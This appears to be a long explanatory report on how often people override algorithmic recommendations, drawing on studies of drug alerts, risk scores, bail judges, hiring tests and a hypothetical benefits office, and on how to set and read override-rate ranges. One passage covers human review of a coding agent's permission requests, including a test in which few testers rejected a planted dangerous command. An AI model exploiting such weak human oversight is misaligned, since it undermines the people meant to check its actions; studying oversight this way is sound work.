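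Rates also vary by type of alert. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies of many kinds of drug alert in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. In one study, based on data from 2009 to 2011, doctors treating outpatients overrode 60% of drug-interaction alerts, 29% of duplicate-drug warnings and 85% of suggestions to substitute a drug from the approved list. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings that a patient's genes affect how the body breaks down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 of these alerts (37%) between 2020 and 2024, including 3 of 75 in emergency care and 64 of 112 in rheumatology.

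Probation and parole services use scoring tools to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, and officers can override the risk level. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, by Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, covers 58,524 assessments in the US federal system from August 2012 to December 2013. Officers overrode 9.4% of them. The rate was 77% for people convicted of sex offences and 5% for people convicted of drug offences.

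Canadian figures fall on both sides of that average. In Quebec, assessors overrode the risk level of 4.1% of 15,744 people sentenced between 2008 and 2011, according to *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments*, an article by MHS, which publishes the tool they used. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2020) reports a rate of 15.4% among 40,539 people in Ontario, with 94% of those overrides raising the risk level.

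The rate in the US state of Georgia looks much higher, at 26%, but it covers only borderline cases. Officers overrode 2,195 of the 8,352 cases in *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), which looked at people released on parole from 2013 to 2015 whose scores were near the line between two levels of supervision. The rate for all parole cases could be quite different, since officers may be readier to change a borderline level than a clear one. In one group of 688 New Mexico prisoners, 447 had scores that pointed to the lowest custody level, but only 30 ended up there after overrides, according to the UNM Institute for Social Research's *Snapshot Analysis of the New Mexico Corrections Department's Prison Population* (February 2024).

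The lowest rate comes from Polish employment offices, which sorted job seekers into three categories. According to *Poland*, an article published by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, early statistics indicated that clerks overrode the computer in just under 1 in 100 cases.

The newest figures concern coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many of them ask for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's agent reject 3% of these requests and 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic doesn't give the number of requests behind these percentages, which cover only requests that users saw. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests.

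Banks let staff override credit scores too, but they generally treat their override rates as internal figures, so lending offers no comparable public number.

### Why the rates differ so much

People tend to choose the option that lets them get on with their work, and in some settings that option is an override.

| Setting | Override rate | What an override takes |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-interaction alerts | 80–90% | Often a single click |
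| Reoffending risk, US federal system | 9% | A supervisor's approval, and often a written justification |
| A coding agent's permission requests | 3% | Stopping the agent in the middle of a task |
| Polish job-seeker profiles | Under 1% | Time to reconsider the case, and possible trouble with a supervisor |

A doctor who overrides nine alerts in ten may be paying as little attention as a clerk who accepts 99 profiles in 100, since overriding is easier for the doctor and accepting is easier for the clerk. The doctor has already chosen a treatment when the alert appears, so accepting the alert means rewriting the prescription. In the Polish offices, the computer proposed a category first, and the clerk could carry on by agreeing. The Polish rules also made it difficult to change a person's category, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research.

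The effort required to override an alert doesn't fully explain override rates. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* reports an override rate of 65.3% at a hospital where doctors had to contact a pharmacist for a password, which changed daily, before they could override an alert. These doctors had at least heard the pharmacist's reasons before overriding.

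Many drug alerts are wrong for the patient. Suppose 85% of alerts are unnecessary, and a careful doctor overrides 95% of those and 20% of the useful ones. The override rate is then about 84%, mostly because the software warns too often. Frequent false alarms can also make overriding a habit, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, and a doctor who overrides out of habit would also have a high rate.

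Reviewers sometimes have a particular reason to disagree with the system. In the study of genetic alerts, clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken this kind of painkiller before. The rate for the remaining patients works out to about 4%. "Patient tolerated before" is one of the most common reasons doctors give for overriding drug alerts, so the patient's history probably explains a large part of that gap. A benefits office would see a similar pattern if its reviewers could open payslips that the AI system never received.

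Officers also sometimes override scores because policy recommends it. US federal policy recommended initially placing sex offenders in the highest risk category while officers assessed them more thoroughly, which largely explains the 77%. Other overrides seem to serve a purpose the score wasn't meant for. Cohen and colleagues found that officers cited electronic monitoring or unpaid financial penalties as reasons, and suggest that workload may have driven these decisions more than any added risk of reoffending.

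The coding-agent figures are useful to compare because they come from users of the same product. Plans come up less often than permission requests and concern what the user actually wants, and asking for a different plan is a normal part of directing the work. A request to run one command among dozens is easy to approve without much scrutiny. Most commands are probably harmless, so a 3% rejection rate could be right. However, when Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic was arguing for replacing most requests with an automated check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, but the setting alone probably doesn't explain a result this low.

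A low override rate doesn't mean people agree with the system. In the Polish government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres said the profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should change. Their clerks still overrode less than 1% of its results.

### When the worry was too many overrides

Organisations set limits on overrides long before they worried about people trusting AI too much. Correctional services use tools that combine facts such as past convictions and employment into a score, and studies have mostly found that these scores predict reoffending better than unaided professional judgement. The designers of these tools allowed overrides for unusual cases but wanted them to be rare.

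The manual for the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory, a risk tool widely used in the United States and Canada, says that assessors should override it in less than 10% of cases and record their reasons. MHS, the tool's publisher, warns in particular against "double dipping", or counting the same problem twice, as when an assessor scores someone's mental health problems and then raises the overall risk level because of them. US federal policy set no percentage but called for overrides to be relatively rare and required a supervising officer to approve each one.

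The Minnesota Department of Corrections' draft *Statewide Risk and Needs Assessment Policy* uses the same 10% differently. Agencies must track their overrides, and a rate above 10% should lead to "further investigation". An agency with good reasons for a rate of 12% could therefore keep it. The draft sets no lower threshold, so a rate of zero would not trigger an investigation.

Neither the draft nor MHS explains why the line is at 10% rather than 5% or 15%. An agency-wide rate can also hide large differences between types of case. The US federal rate of 9.4% would pass, but the rate was 77% for one type of offence and 3% to 12% for the others. Officers also raised risk levels far more readily than they lowered them. They overrode the tool's rating for 12.5% of the people it rated low risk and 0.2% of those it rated high risk, who could only move down.

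Lenders count overrides in each direction separately. Approving a loan applicant who scores below the bank's cut-off is a low-side override, and rejecting one who scores above it is a high-side override. Low-side overrides can leave the bank with loans that default, while high-side overrides turn away people who would probably have repaid. Either can involve discrimination if staff make exceptions more readily for some groups than for others. The bank can track whether applicants approved through low-side overrides repay, but it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have.

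US bank supervisors treated a high override rate as a problem with the model as much as with the staff. In their 2011 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to examine the reasons for overrides and track how they turned out. The guidance says that overrides that are frequent, or that consistently improve on the model, are often a sign that the model needs revision. This is a helpful counter to the approach in correctional agencies, where suspicion falls mainly on the officer.

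### Bands in current guidance

Writers on AI governance now worry about low override rates as well, because a reviewer who accepts everything offers no protection. One online compliance guide to the EU's AI Act says a rate consistently below 2–5% may mean people accept recommendations without real scrutiny, while one above 20–30% may mean the system performs poorly or its users disagree with its logic. Figures like these appeal to managers who need a number for a monitoring plan.

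Neither the guide nor the field records provide data to support these thresholds. Nobody has shown that reviewers who override 5% to 20% of decisions catch more errors than reviewers outside that range. Override rates for drug alerts would be far above the range and those for Polish job-seeker profiles below it, but in both cases investigators learned what was wrong by looking at the work itself. The coding-agent rate of 3% falls between 2% and 5%, where the guide gives no clear interpretation.

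A fixed band also fails because the appropriate override rate depends on how often the AI system is wrong. Suppose the benefits office's system makes 1,000 recommendations a week, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers override 200. At least 150 of those overrides must replace correct recommendations, so review has at least tripled the number of wrong decisions. A threshold of 20–30% would trigger an alert only after that point. If a better system has an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors and overturns only 0.5% of the correct recommendations has an override rate of 1.3%, which the guide would flag as possible automation bias even though the reviewer is performing very well.

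The same guide also recommends basing the expected range on the system's documented accuracy and the type of decision. This is better advice than the guide's percentages, which an office doesn't need if it sets its range this way.

*The Smarter Choice for* (2026), 4Spot Consulting's guide to AI in recruitment, advises measuring the override rate for 90 days and then watching for drift, with a different range for each type of decision. It gives no percentages. Such a baseline can reveal change, but it can't show whether the original rate was appropriate. If reviewers approved everything without reading it during those 90 days, the baseline would be zero, and the first reviewer who started to check might be investigated for deviating from it.

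### Working out a range for the benefits office

The benefits office can derive a target range for its override rate from three quantities. The first is how often the AI is wrong, which the office can estimate from blind second reviews of past claims. The other two are what share of those errors reviewers should catch and how many correct recommendations they may overturn. The office has to choose these two based on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

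Suppose the office estimates from second reviews that the AI's error rate is between 4% and 6%. It wants reviewers to catch 70–90% of errors and accepts that they will overturn 1–3% of correct recommendations. The formula for the override rate then gives the two ends of the target range.

| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate | 4% | 6% |
| Share of errors caught | 70% | 90% |
| Share of correct recommendations overturned | 1% | 3% |
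| Errors overridden, per 1,000 | 28 | 54 |
| Correct recommendations overridden, per 1,000 | 10 | 28 |
| Override rate | 3.8% | 8.2% |

The range is therefore about 3.8% to 8.2%. Each number has a reason behind it, so the office can recalculate the range when the AI system changes. If an update lowers the error rate to between 1% and 2%, the same requirements give a range of about 1.7% to 4.7%.

The lower limit also includes some mistakes, since about 10 of its 38 overrides overturn correct recommendations. If the AI is wrong 4% of the time, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors and never overturns a correct recommendation would have an override rate of 3.2%, which is below the range. The office could lower the limit to 2.8%, which assumes no wrong overrides, or keep it at 3.8% and accept that some inquiries will find that the reviewer did well.

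A more serious weakness is that a reviewer can miss many more errors without leaving the range. If the AI's error rate is 5% and a reviewer overturns 2% of the correct recommendations, the reviewer's override rate stays above 3.8% until the share of errors caught falls below 38%, about half of what the office requires. If the reviewer overturns 3% of the correct recommendations, the share caught can fall to 19%. The range can detect reviewers who have almost stopped checking, but the office needs its seeded cases and second reviews to detect smaller declines.

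### Allowing for chance

Override rates fluctuate from week to week even if nothing changes. With a true rate of p and n recommendations, about 95% of weekly results fall within

±1.96 × √(p(1−p) ÷ n)

of the true rate. At a rate of 5%, this is about ±1.4 percentage points for 1,000 recommendations and ±4.3 points for 100. The office as a whole can therefore compare its weekly figure with the range, but a single reviewer who handles 100 claims a week can't sensibly be judged on one week. A reviewer whose true rate is 5% might record anything from 1% to 9%.

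Suppose ten reviewers handle 100 claims each a week, and all have a true override rate of 5.9%, near the middle of the target range. On average, about three of them will fall outside the range each week by chance. A manager who called them in every week would be asking them to explain random variation, and the reviewers would soon learn to ignore these meetings.

After ten weeks, each reviewer has handled 1,000 claims, and the margin of error falls to about 1.4 points. The office can react sooner to extreme results. A reviewer with a true override rate of 3.8%, the lowest the office considers normal, has only about a 2% chance of making no overrides in a week of 100 claims. One such week is reason to check a few files, and two in a row are very unlikely to be chance.

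The formula assumes that claims are independent, which isn't quite true. If the AI misreads a new type of payslip, dozens of similar errors may arrive in the same week. Real rates will therefore vary more than the formula predicts, so the office should check its margins against its own past weeks.

### Separate ranges for different decisions

A single range for all claims has the same flaw as the 10% ceiling in corrections. Suppose 770 of the office's 1,000 weekly claims are simple, and the AI is wrong on 2% of them, while the other 230 come from self-employed people, and it is wrong on 15% of those. The AI then makes about 50 errors a week. If reviewers must meet the same requirements as before, the target range is about 2.4–4.7% for simple claims and 11–16% for claims from self-employed people.

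Suppose reviewers override 6% of each type of claim. The overall rate is then 6%, well inside the general range, but the review is failing on both types. On self-employed claims, reviewers make 14 overrides, but about 35 recommendations are wrong, so they miss at least 20 errors. On simple claims, they make 46 overrides, but only about 15 recommendations are wrong, so they overturn at least 30 correct ones. Separate ranges for each type would flag both problems.

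The office could also separate overrides by direction, as the lenders do. If it considers a wrongful refusal much worse than a wrongful grant, it can let reviewers overturn up to 5% of correct refusals while keeping the limit for correct grants at 2%. The upper end of the range will then be higher for refusals.

Dividing claims into more types leaves fewer in each group. At an override rate of 13%, the margin of error for 230 self-employed claims is about ±4.3 points in one week, almost as wide as the target range, and about ±2.2 points over four weeks. An office of this size can probably monitor only two or three types of claim usefully, because with twenty, chance alone would trigger many alarms.

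### What to do when the rate leaves the range

The office should start with the explanations that are easiest to check, such as a change in what its log counts as an override, a shift in the mix of claims or a supplier's update to the AI system. It should also confirm that the claims were reviewed, because the log may record decisions that skipped review as acceptances. 4Spot Consulting recommends separately tracking whether required reviews take place, and gives the example of one that happens for only 60% of decisions.

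If the rate is still too low, the next step is a blind second review of accepted claims. If the review turns up few errors because the AI has improved, the office should change the range. If it turns up many, managers need to ask why the reviewers missed them, and should check workload and access to documents before blaming anyone. The office also has to reopen the affected decisions, because fixing the procedure doesn't help claimants who were already wrongly refused.

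If the override rate is too high, somebody should reread the overrides to find out why, because the rate would be the same whether the AI or the reviewers were wrong. The AI may have started to misapply a rule, in which case the office may have to stop using its recommendations for that type of claim until the supplier fixes it. Or reviewers may have misunderstood a rule that the AI applies correctly.

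Anyone investigating a breach of the target range has to read some of the files, because the reasons recorded in the log are of limited help. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the most common reasons for overriding drug alerts, such as "Will monitor", gave little insight into whether doctors were tired of alerts. In the US federal system, officers filed 3,121 overrides as discretionary, but their written explanations showed that 45% belonged in categories that policy already covered.

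### Why the range should not become a target

Reviewers who know that the minimum override rate is 3.8% can reach it without checking anything. A reviewer who has made two overrides by late in the week can add two more by changing payments from 140 euros to 139.50. These token overrides harm nobody, but they make the review look more thorough in the log than it is.

Other ways of reaching the minimum are harmful. A reviewer who approves 1,000 claims without reading them and then reverses 38 at random to satisfy the manager will leave about 84 wrong decisions instead of 50. An upper limit can also do harm, because a conscientious reviewer whose override rate is close to 8.2% may let the next error through to avoid an awkward conversation.

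This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have to meet it as a target. The usual response is to treat the range as a reason to ask questions, as Minnesota's draft does with its 10%, and to keep it out of appraisals, bonuses and league tables. The office can also discourage token overrides by counting only changes above a certain amount, and check for overrides that cluster on Friday afternoons or rates that stay just above the minimum month after month.

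Reviewers may still treat the range as a target if an inquiry is unpleasant enough. An office can reduce this incentive by making inquiries routine. Each month it could examine a few randomly chosen files from reviewers whose rates are well inside the range, as well as files from reviewers outside it. Reviewers could then no longer be sure of avoiding an inquiry by staying in the range, and a visit from the quality team would not imply that they had done something wrong.

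## Whether human overrides improve decisions

The benefits office can use blind second reviews to check whether its overrides improve decisions, because its rules usually give a right answer that a reviewer can work out from the file. Many other decisions depend on predictions, such as whether a defendant will return to court or an applicant will stay in the job. These predictions can be checked only later, and often only if the decision went one way, such as releasing the defendant or hiring the applicant.

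### When the other outcome is invisible

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant until trial, but the judge detains him. He can't miss a court date or commit a crime outside while he is in jail, so nobody learns whether he would have. If the judge instead releases someone the algorithm would have detained, the outcome is visible. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Counting offences among released defendants doesn't solve it, since the judges may have detained the people most likely to offend.

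One solution relies on different judges seeing similar defendants. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases from 2016 to 2020 in a large American city. A scoring tool added up points for facts such as age and prior arrests, then recommended release or detention. The 62 judges overrode 18% of its recommendations. They worked rotating shifts, so which judge a defendant got was close to random.

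For example, suppose one judge releases 80% of defendants with low risk scores, and 12% of those released miss court or are arrested again. Another judge releases 90% of a similar group, and 13% of those released do so. Extending the line through these two points to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 14% for the whole group, including the people both judges would have detained. This is the expected misconduct rate for an algorithm that releases everyone in the group. Repeating the calculation with different cut-off scores gives an estimate for the algorithm at every release rate.

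Angelova and colleagues then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge overrides the algorithm only because she is more lenient, and ranks defendants by risk in the same order, she gets the same result as the algorithm. Any difference therefore reflects how well she predicts misconduct.

Most judges predicted misconduct badly. They raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random, though this figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

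Among the defendants whom the judges released, 15.9% missed court or faced a new arrest. If the judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have done so, which means that the detained defendants were, on average, less risky than those released. Releasing everyone would still have led to somewhat more incidents in total, because more people would have been free.

Judges may care more about violent crime than about missed court dates, so Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis with violent offences only, and again with each type of misconduct weighted by its cost to society. The results were similar. They also assumed that judges pursue the only aim the law allows, preventing misconduct before trial, so a judge who detained people for other reasons would look like a poor predictor.

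Another method is to randomise whether the decision-maker sees the recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 1,900 hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature. The judge saw a risk tool's advice in a randomly chosen share of cases. The judge departed from the tool's recommendation in about 30% of cases without seeing it and in about 25% after seeing it. The advice therefore had some influence, but the judge's error rate stayed the same. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble.

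This result and the one from the other city can both be right, although they appear to conflict. The Wisconsin tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and the judge required it in about 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues count needless strictness as an error, whereas Angelova and colleagues remove its effect by comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate. A judge can be worse than a tool at ranking defendants by risk and still be right to override it when the tool's threshold is too strict.

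### Following up new employees

Employers can't see how long the applicants they rejected would have stayed. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that hired for a simple service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but let managers hire whomever they preferred. New employees stayed about 25% longer after the firms began using the test, so it provided useful information.

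Managers made an exception to the test's ranking when they hired a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool was not hired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one was not. Among 445 managers, those with an exception rate one standard deviation above average hired people who left 6–7% sooner, even compared with managers at the same location. If managers had made exceptions only when they had information the test missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better people.

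The firms didn't assign managers to make more or fewer exceptions, so this is a correlation and may not reflect poor judgment by managers. For example, the green applicants in some pools may have been unusually weak. To check, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than those reds. This comes close to showing what would have happened if managers had hired the higher-rated applicants first, although it covers only people who were still available later.

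The data also don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one turned the job down would appear to have made an exception. The result held when the researchers used only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. Managers also didn't seem to be giving up loyalty for productivity. The firms had recorded output per hour for about a quarter of the employees, and in that group, managers who made more exceptions didn't hire faster workers.

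### Correcting a wrong score

The bail and hiring studies measure whether people improve on an algorithm that is working as intended, but a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed how people act when an algorithm malfunctions. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to send for investigation, and from August 2016 they saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for most families. For some time the system miscalculated some inputs, often recording a zero where a family had a history with the authorities. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the scores staff should have seen for 11,802 calls.

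Staff often made up for the mistake. When the screen showed a score of 11 to 15 but the correct score was higher, they sent almost 60% of calls for investigation, compared with about 30% of other calls with the same displayed score. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high. The system labelled the riskiest calls as mandatory investigations, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close one. They investigated 66% of all calls with this label and 57% of those that had it only because of the mistake.

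A correct score is only the tool's estimate, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that a decision was right. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore also looked at what social workers did after visiting the families, as a form of expert re-review. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, but for only 15% of the others. This suggests that the staff had recognised families who needed help. The comparison doesn't cover calls the staff closed, because nobody visited those families.

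In an experiment, researchers can plant an error and so know the right answer. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise marked 5 out of 10, with a list of which of the five answers were correct. Half the teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers and a fair mark of 8, while the rest saw one with a single correct answer and a fair mark of 2. The researchers also randomly assigned teachers to read that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system.

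When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave a new mark that was on average 1.4 points from the fair one. Those who thought it came from an AI were about 0.3 points further away, a distance 22% larger. That estimate adjusts for the teachers' backgrounds and locations, and the raw averages differ by only about 14%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no clear difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

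The harsh mark was 3 points from the fair one, and on average teachers left almost half of that error uncorrected even when they thought a colleague had made it. The experiment was a survey with a single exercise and no real pupil, and teachers might take more care with their own classes. But a similar tendency in a benefits office would cost claimants money, because reviewers would let an AI's wrongful refusal stand more readily than a colleague's.

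Goulas and colleagues think harshness made the AI seem competent. In their analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks. They treat this as only suggestive, because the teachers rated the AI's ability after choosing a mark and may have been justifying their choice.

### People with AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 to test whether a person and an AI system together do better than whichever of them is better alone. In nearly all of the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as a reviewer does. The paper measured differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

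People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the experiments, in which the AI was equally accurate, show this pattern.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
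|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The researchers' explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely recognise fake reviews, for example, has little basis for overriding a system that usually identifies them correctly.

Those experiments mostly predate today's generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and analyse 420 newer papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measurements, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Results also varied widely between experiments, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.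 Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this wasn't a controlled comparison.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found an exception to the average. People answered 55.5% of questions correctly on their own, and people working with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did better than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers. But working through a problem with an AI is quite different from approving its finished recommendation, and current models are much stronger than GPT-4o. If the pattern from the older experiments holds, people who review the output of current models will usually need to know something the AI doesn't to improve accuracy.

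### Information the AI lacks

The better and worse bail judges overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the tool ignored, which helped only the judges who could tell which parts of it mattered. In a survey by Angelova and colleagues, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also gave too much weight to details like an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

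In Allegheny County, hotline staff could hear the call and open the family's records, including the history that the faulty score had missed. They had also learned to make these decisions before the county introduced the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe that both helped, but they can't tell from their data how much each contributed, or whether staff who started after the tool was introduced would do as well.

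Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists also did better when they had information the AI lacked, but that seeing the AI's predictions didn't improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's predictions and their own judgments as independent, although both were based partly on the same evidence. A benefits reviewer would make this second mistake by reading a claimant's income from a payslip and becoming much more confident because the AI gave the same figure. If the AI read the same payslip, its agreement adds almost nothing, because a misprint would mislead them both.

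The benefits office could sort its own overrides by whether the reviewer had information the AI lacked. Maria, the reviewer from the earlier example, made 49 overrides, of which 30 were right. Suppose 25 relied on a document or phone call that the AI never had, and 22 of those were right. The other 24 reinterpreted evidence the AI had already used, and only 8 were right. The office would then have good reason to leave the first kind alone and ask Maria to get a colleague's view before making the second. It could also give the AI the missing documents, though Maria's overrides would then become less useful.

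### Feedback on past overrides

Reviewers can't easily learn which of their overrides were mistakes if they never hear about the outcomes. The recruiters in the hiring study generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to discover that the people they hired as exceptions left early. Hoffman and colleagues suggest telling managers more about how their hires turn out, or tying pay more closely to performance, but they didn't test either idea.

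The feedback people normally get can make their decisions worse. A bail judge hears about released defendants who commit crimes, but never about detained defendants who would not have. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the less skilled judges became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable fall in misconduct. Benefits reviewers could react in the same way to a newspaper story about a fraudster whose claim their office had approved.

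Public pressure can reduce overrides without doing much to improve decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. The election gave them a reason to avoid blame but no feedback or new information about which defendants were dangerous.

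Feedback would be more useful if it covered a random sample of decisions, including accepted recommendations. The benefits office already collects this information through its blind second reviews and only has to pass the results on to reviewers. A reviewer would probably learn more from seeing ten past overrides, with the second official's decision and reasons for each, than from a monthly percentage.

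### Consistency across reviewers and groups

Some of the bail judges released just over 70% of defendants and others more than 95%, so whether a defendant was released depended partly on which judge was on shift. The judges' skill was fairly stable. When misconduct rates from the first half of the period predicted that one judge would do 1 percentage point worse than another, relative to the algorithm, that judge did about 0.7 points worse in the second half. Years of experience and the tendency to override didn't predict skill, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

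Restricting overrides to the best reviewers would be difficult because they are hard to identify. Angelova and colleagues had an average of about 610 cases per judge and still considered most estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on. A benefits office would face the same problem, even though it can check decisions directly.

Overrides can also affect groups differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which widened the racial gap in detention. They found no such effect in Allegheny County. In the bail study with 62 judges, about a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants with the same underlying risk, and the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer.

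The benefits office can look for unequal treatment by comparing how often reviewers overturn refusals for different groups, but a difference alone doesn't prove it. Suppose reviewers overturn 8% of refusals for claimants who write fluent letters and 3% for those who don't. The AI may wrongly refuse the first group more often, or the reviewers may read that group's files more sympathetically. A blind second review of refusals from both groups, including those the reviewers let stand, can distinguish between these explanations.

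## How an AI suggestion anchors the reviewer's judgement

An ordinary reviewer sees the AI's recommendation before deciding, unlike the official who does a blind second review. Two equally competent people can therefore read the same payslips and arrive at different amounts because one of them started from the AI's figure. Psychologists have studied this anchoring effect since long before benefits offices used AI, and they still disagree about its cause. There is also a newer dispute about whether following an AI's advice should count as anchoring.

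### Anchoring on a random number

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to estimate what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. They first spun a wheel numbered 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

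The two numbers on the wheel were 55 apart and the two median estimates were 20 apart, about 36% of that gap. The wheel had nothing to do with the United Nations, so it shouldn't have affected the estimates at all.

Experience doesn't remove the anchoring effect. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence, and the roll shifted their sentences up or down. In another experiment, researchers altered the listing prices of houses. Estate agents with an average of seven to nine years of experience anchored on those prices as heavily as students did. The students admitted the price had influenced them, but the agents mostly insisted they had gone by the property and the neighbourhood.

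The older of the two main explanations is insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor and stop adjusting too soon, once they reach an answer that seems plausible. On this account, the reviewer who changed 140 euros a week to 120 instead of 95 lowered the AI's figure only until it no longer looked wrong.

The psychologists Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed the other explanation, selective accessibility, in the 1990s. People compare the true answer with the anchor by asking whether the two might be equal, which brings to mind facts that fit the anchor. Those facts are still fresh when people make their own estimate. A reviewer who wonders whether 140 euros could be right looks for rent, children and low earnings, and looks less closely at facts that point to 95.

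If anchoring happens because people stop adjusting too soon, hurrying them should leave them closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this prediction in four studies with 898 participants and couldn't confirm it. In two of the studies, participants answered on a visual scale or chose between two options so that they could respond faster, and the anchoring effect disappeared. The researchers would discard the current version of the model, but they still think some theory of adjustment is the most promising approach.

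The evidence for selective accessibility is also uncertain, since other researchers reported in 2019 that they had failed to replicate one of its key results. An office therefore can't be sure that a few more minutes per claim will reduce the influence of the AI's figure. More time may help in other ways, such as by letting the reviewer open another document.

### Weight of advice

Unlike the wheel, an AI recommendation usually contains useful information, so some movement towards it is sensible. Researchers who study advice measure how far people move. They ask for an initial estimate, show the advice and then ask for a final estimate:

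weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

Someone who first estimates 40, receives advice of 70 and ends at 55 has moved 15 of the 30 points towards the advice, which is a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely. The weight is negative if the person moves away from the advice.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on how far people move towards advice. On average, they move about 30% of the way. The figure was about 45% in an experiment with algorithmic advice and about 54% for family doctors who assessed cancer risk with an AI system.

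The measure is undefined when the initial estimate equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero. In the benefits office, this would exclude every claim on which the reviewer and the AI agreed from the start. It also produces extreme values when the initial estimate and the advice are close. If the initial estimate is 69, the advice 70 and the final estimate 65, the weight is −4. Researchers often replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1, which can hide how strongly some people react. An average of 0.5 may mean that everyone moved halfway towards the advice, or that half adopted it and half ignored it.

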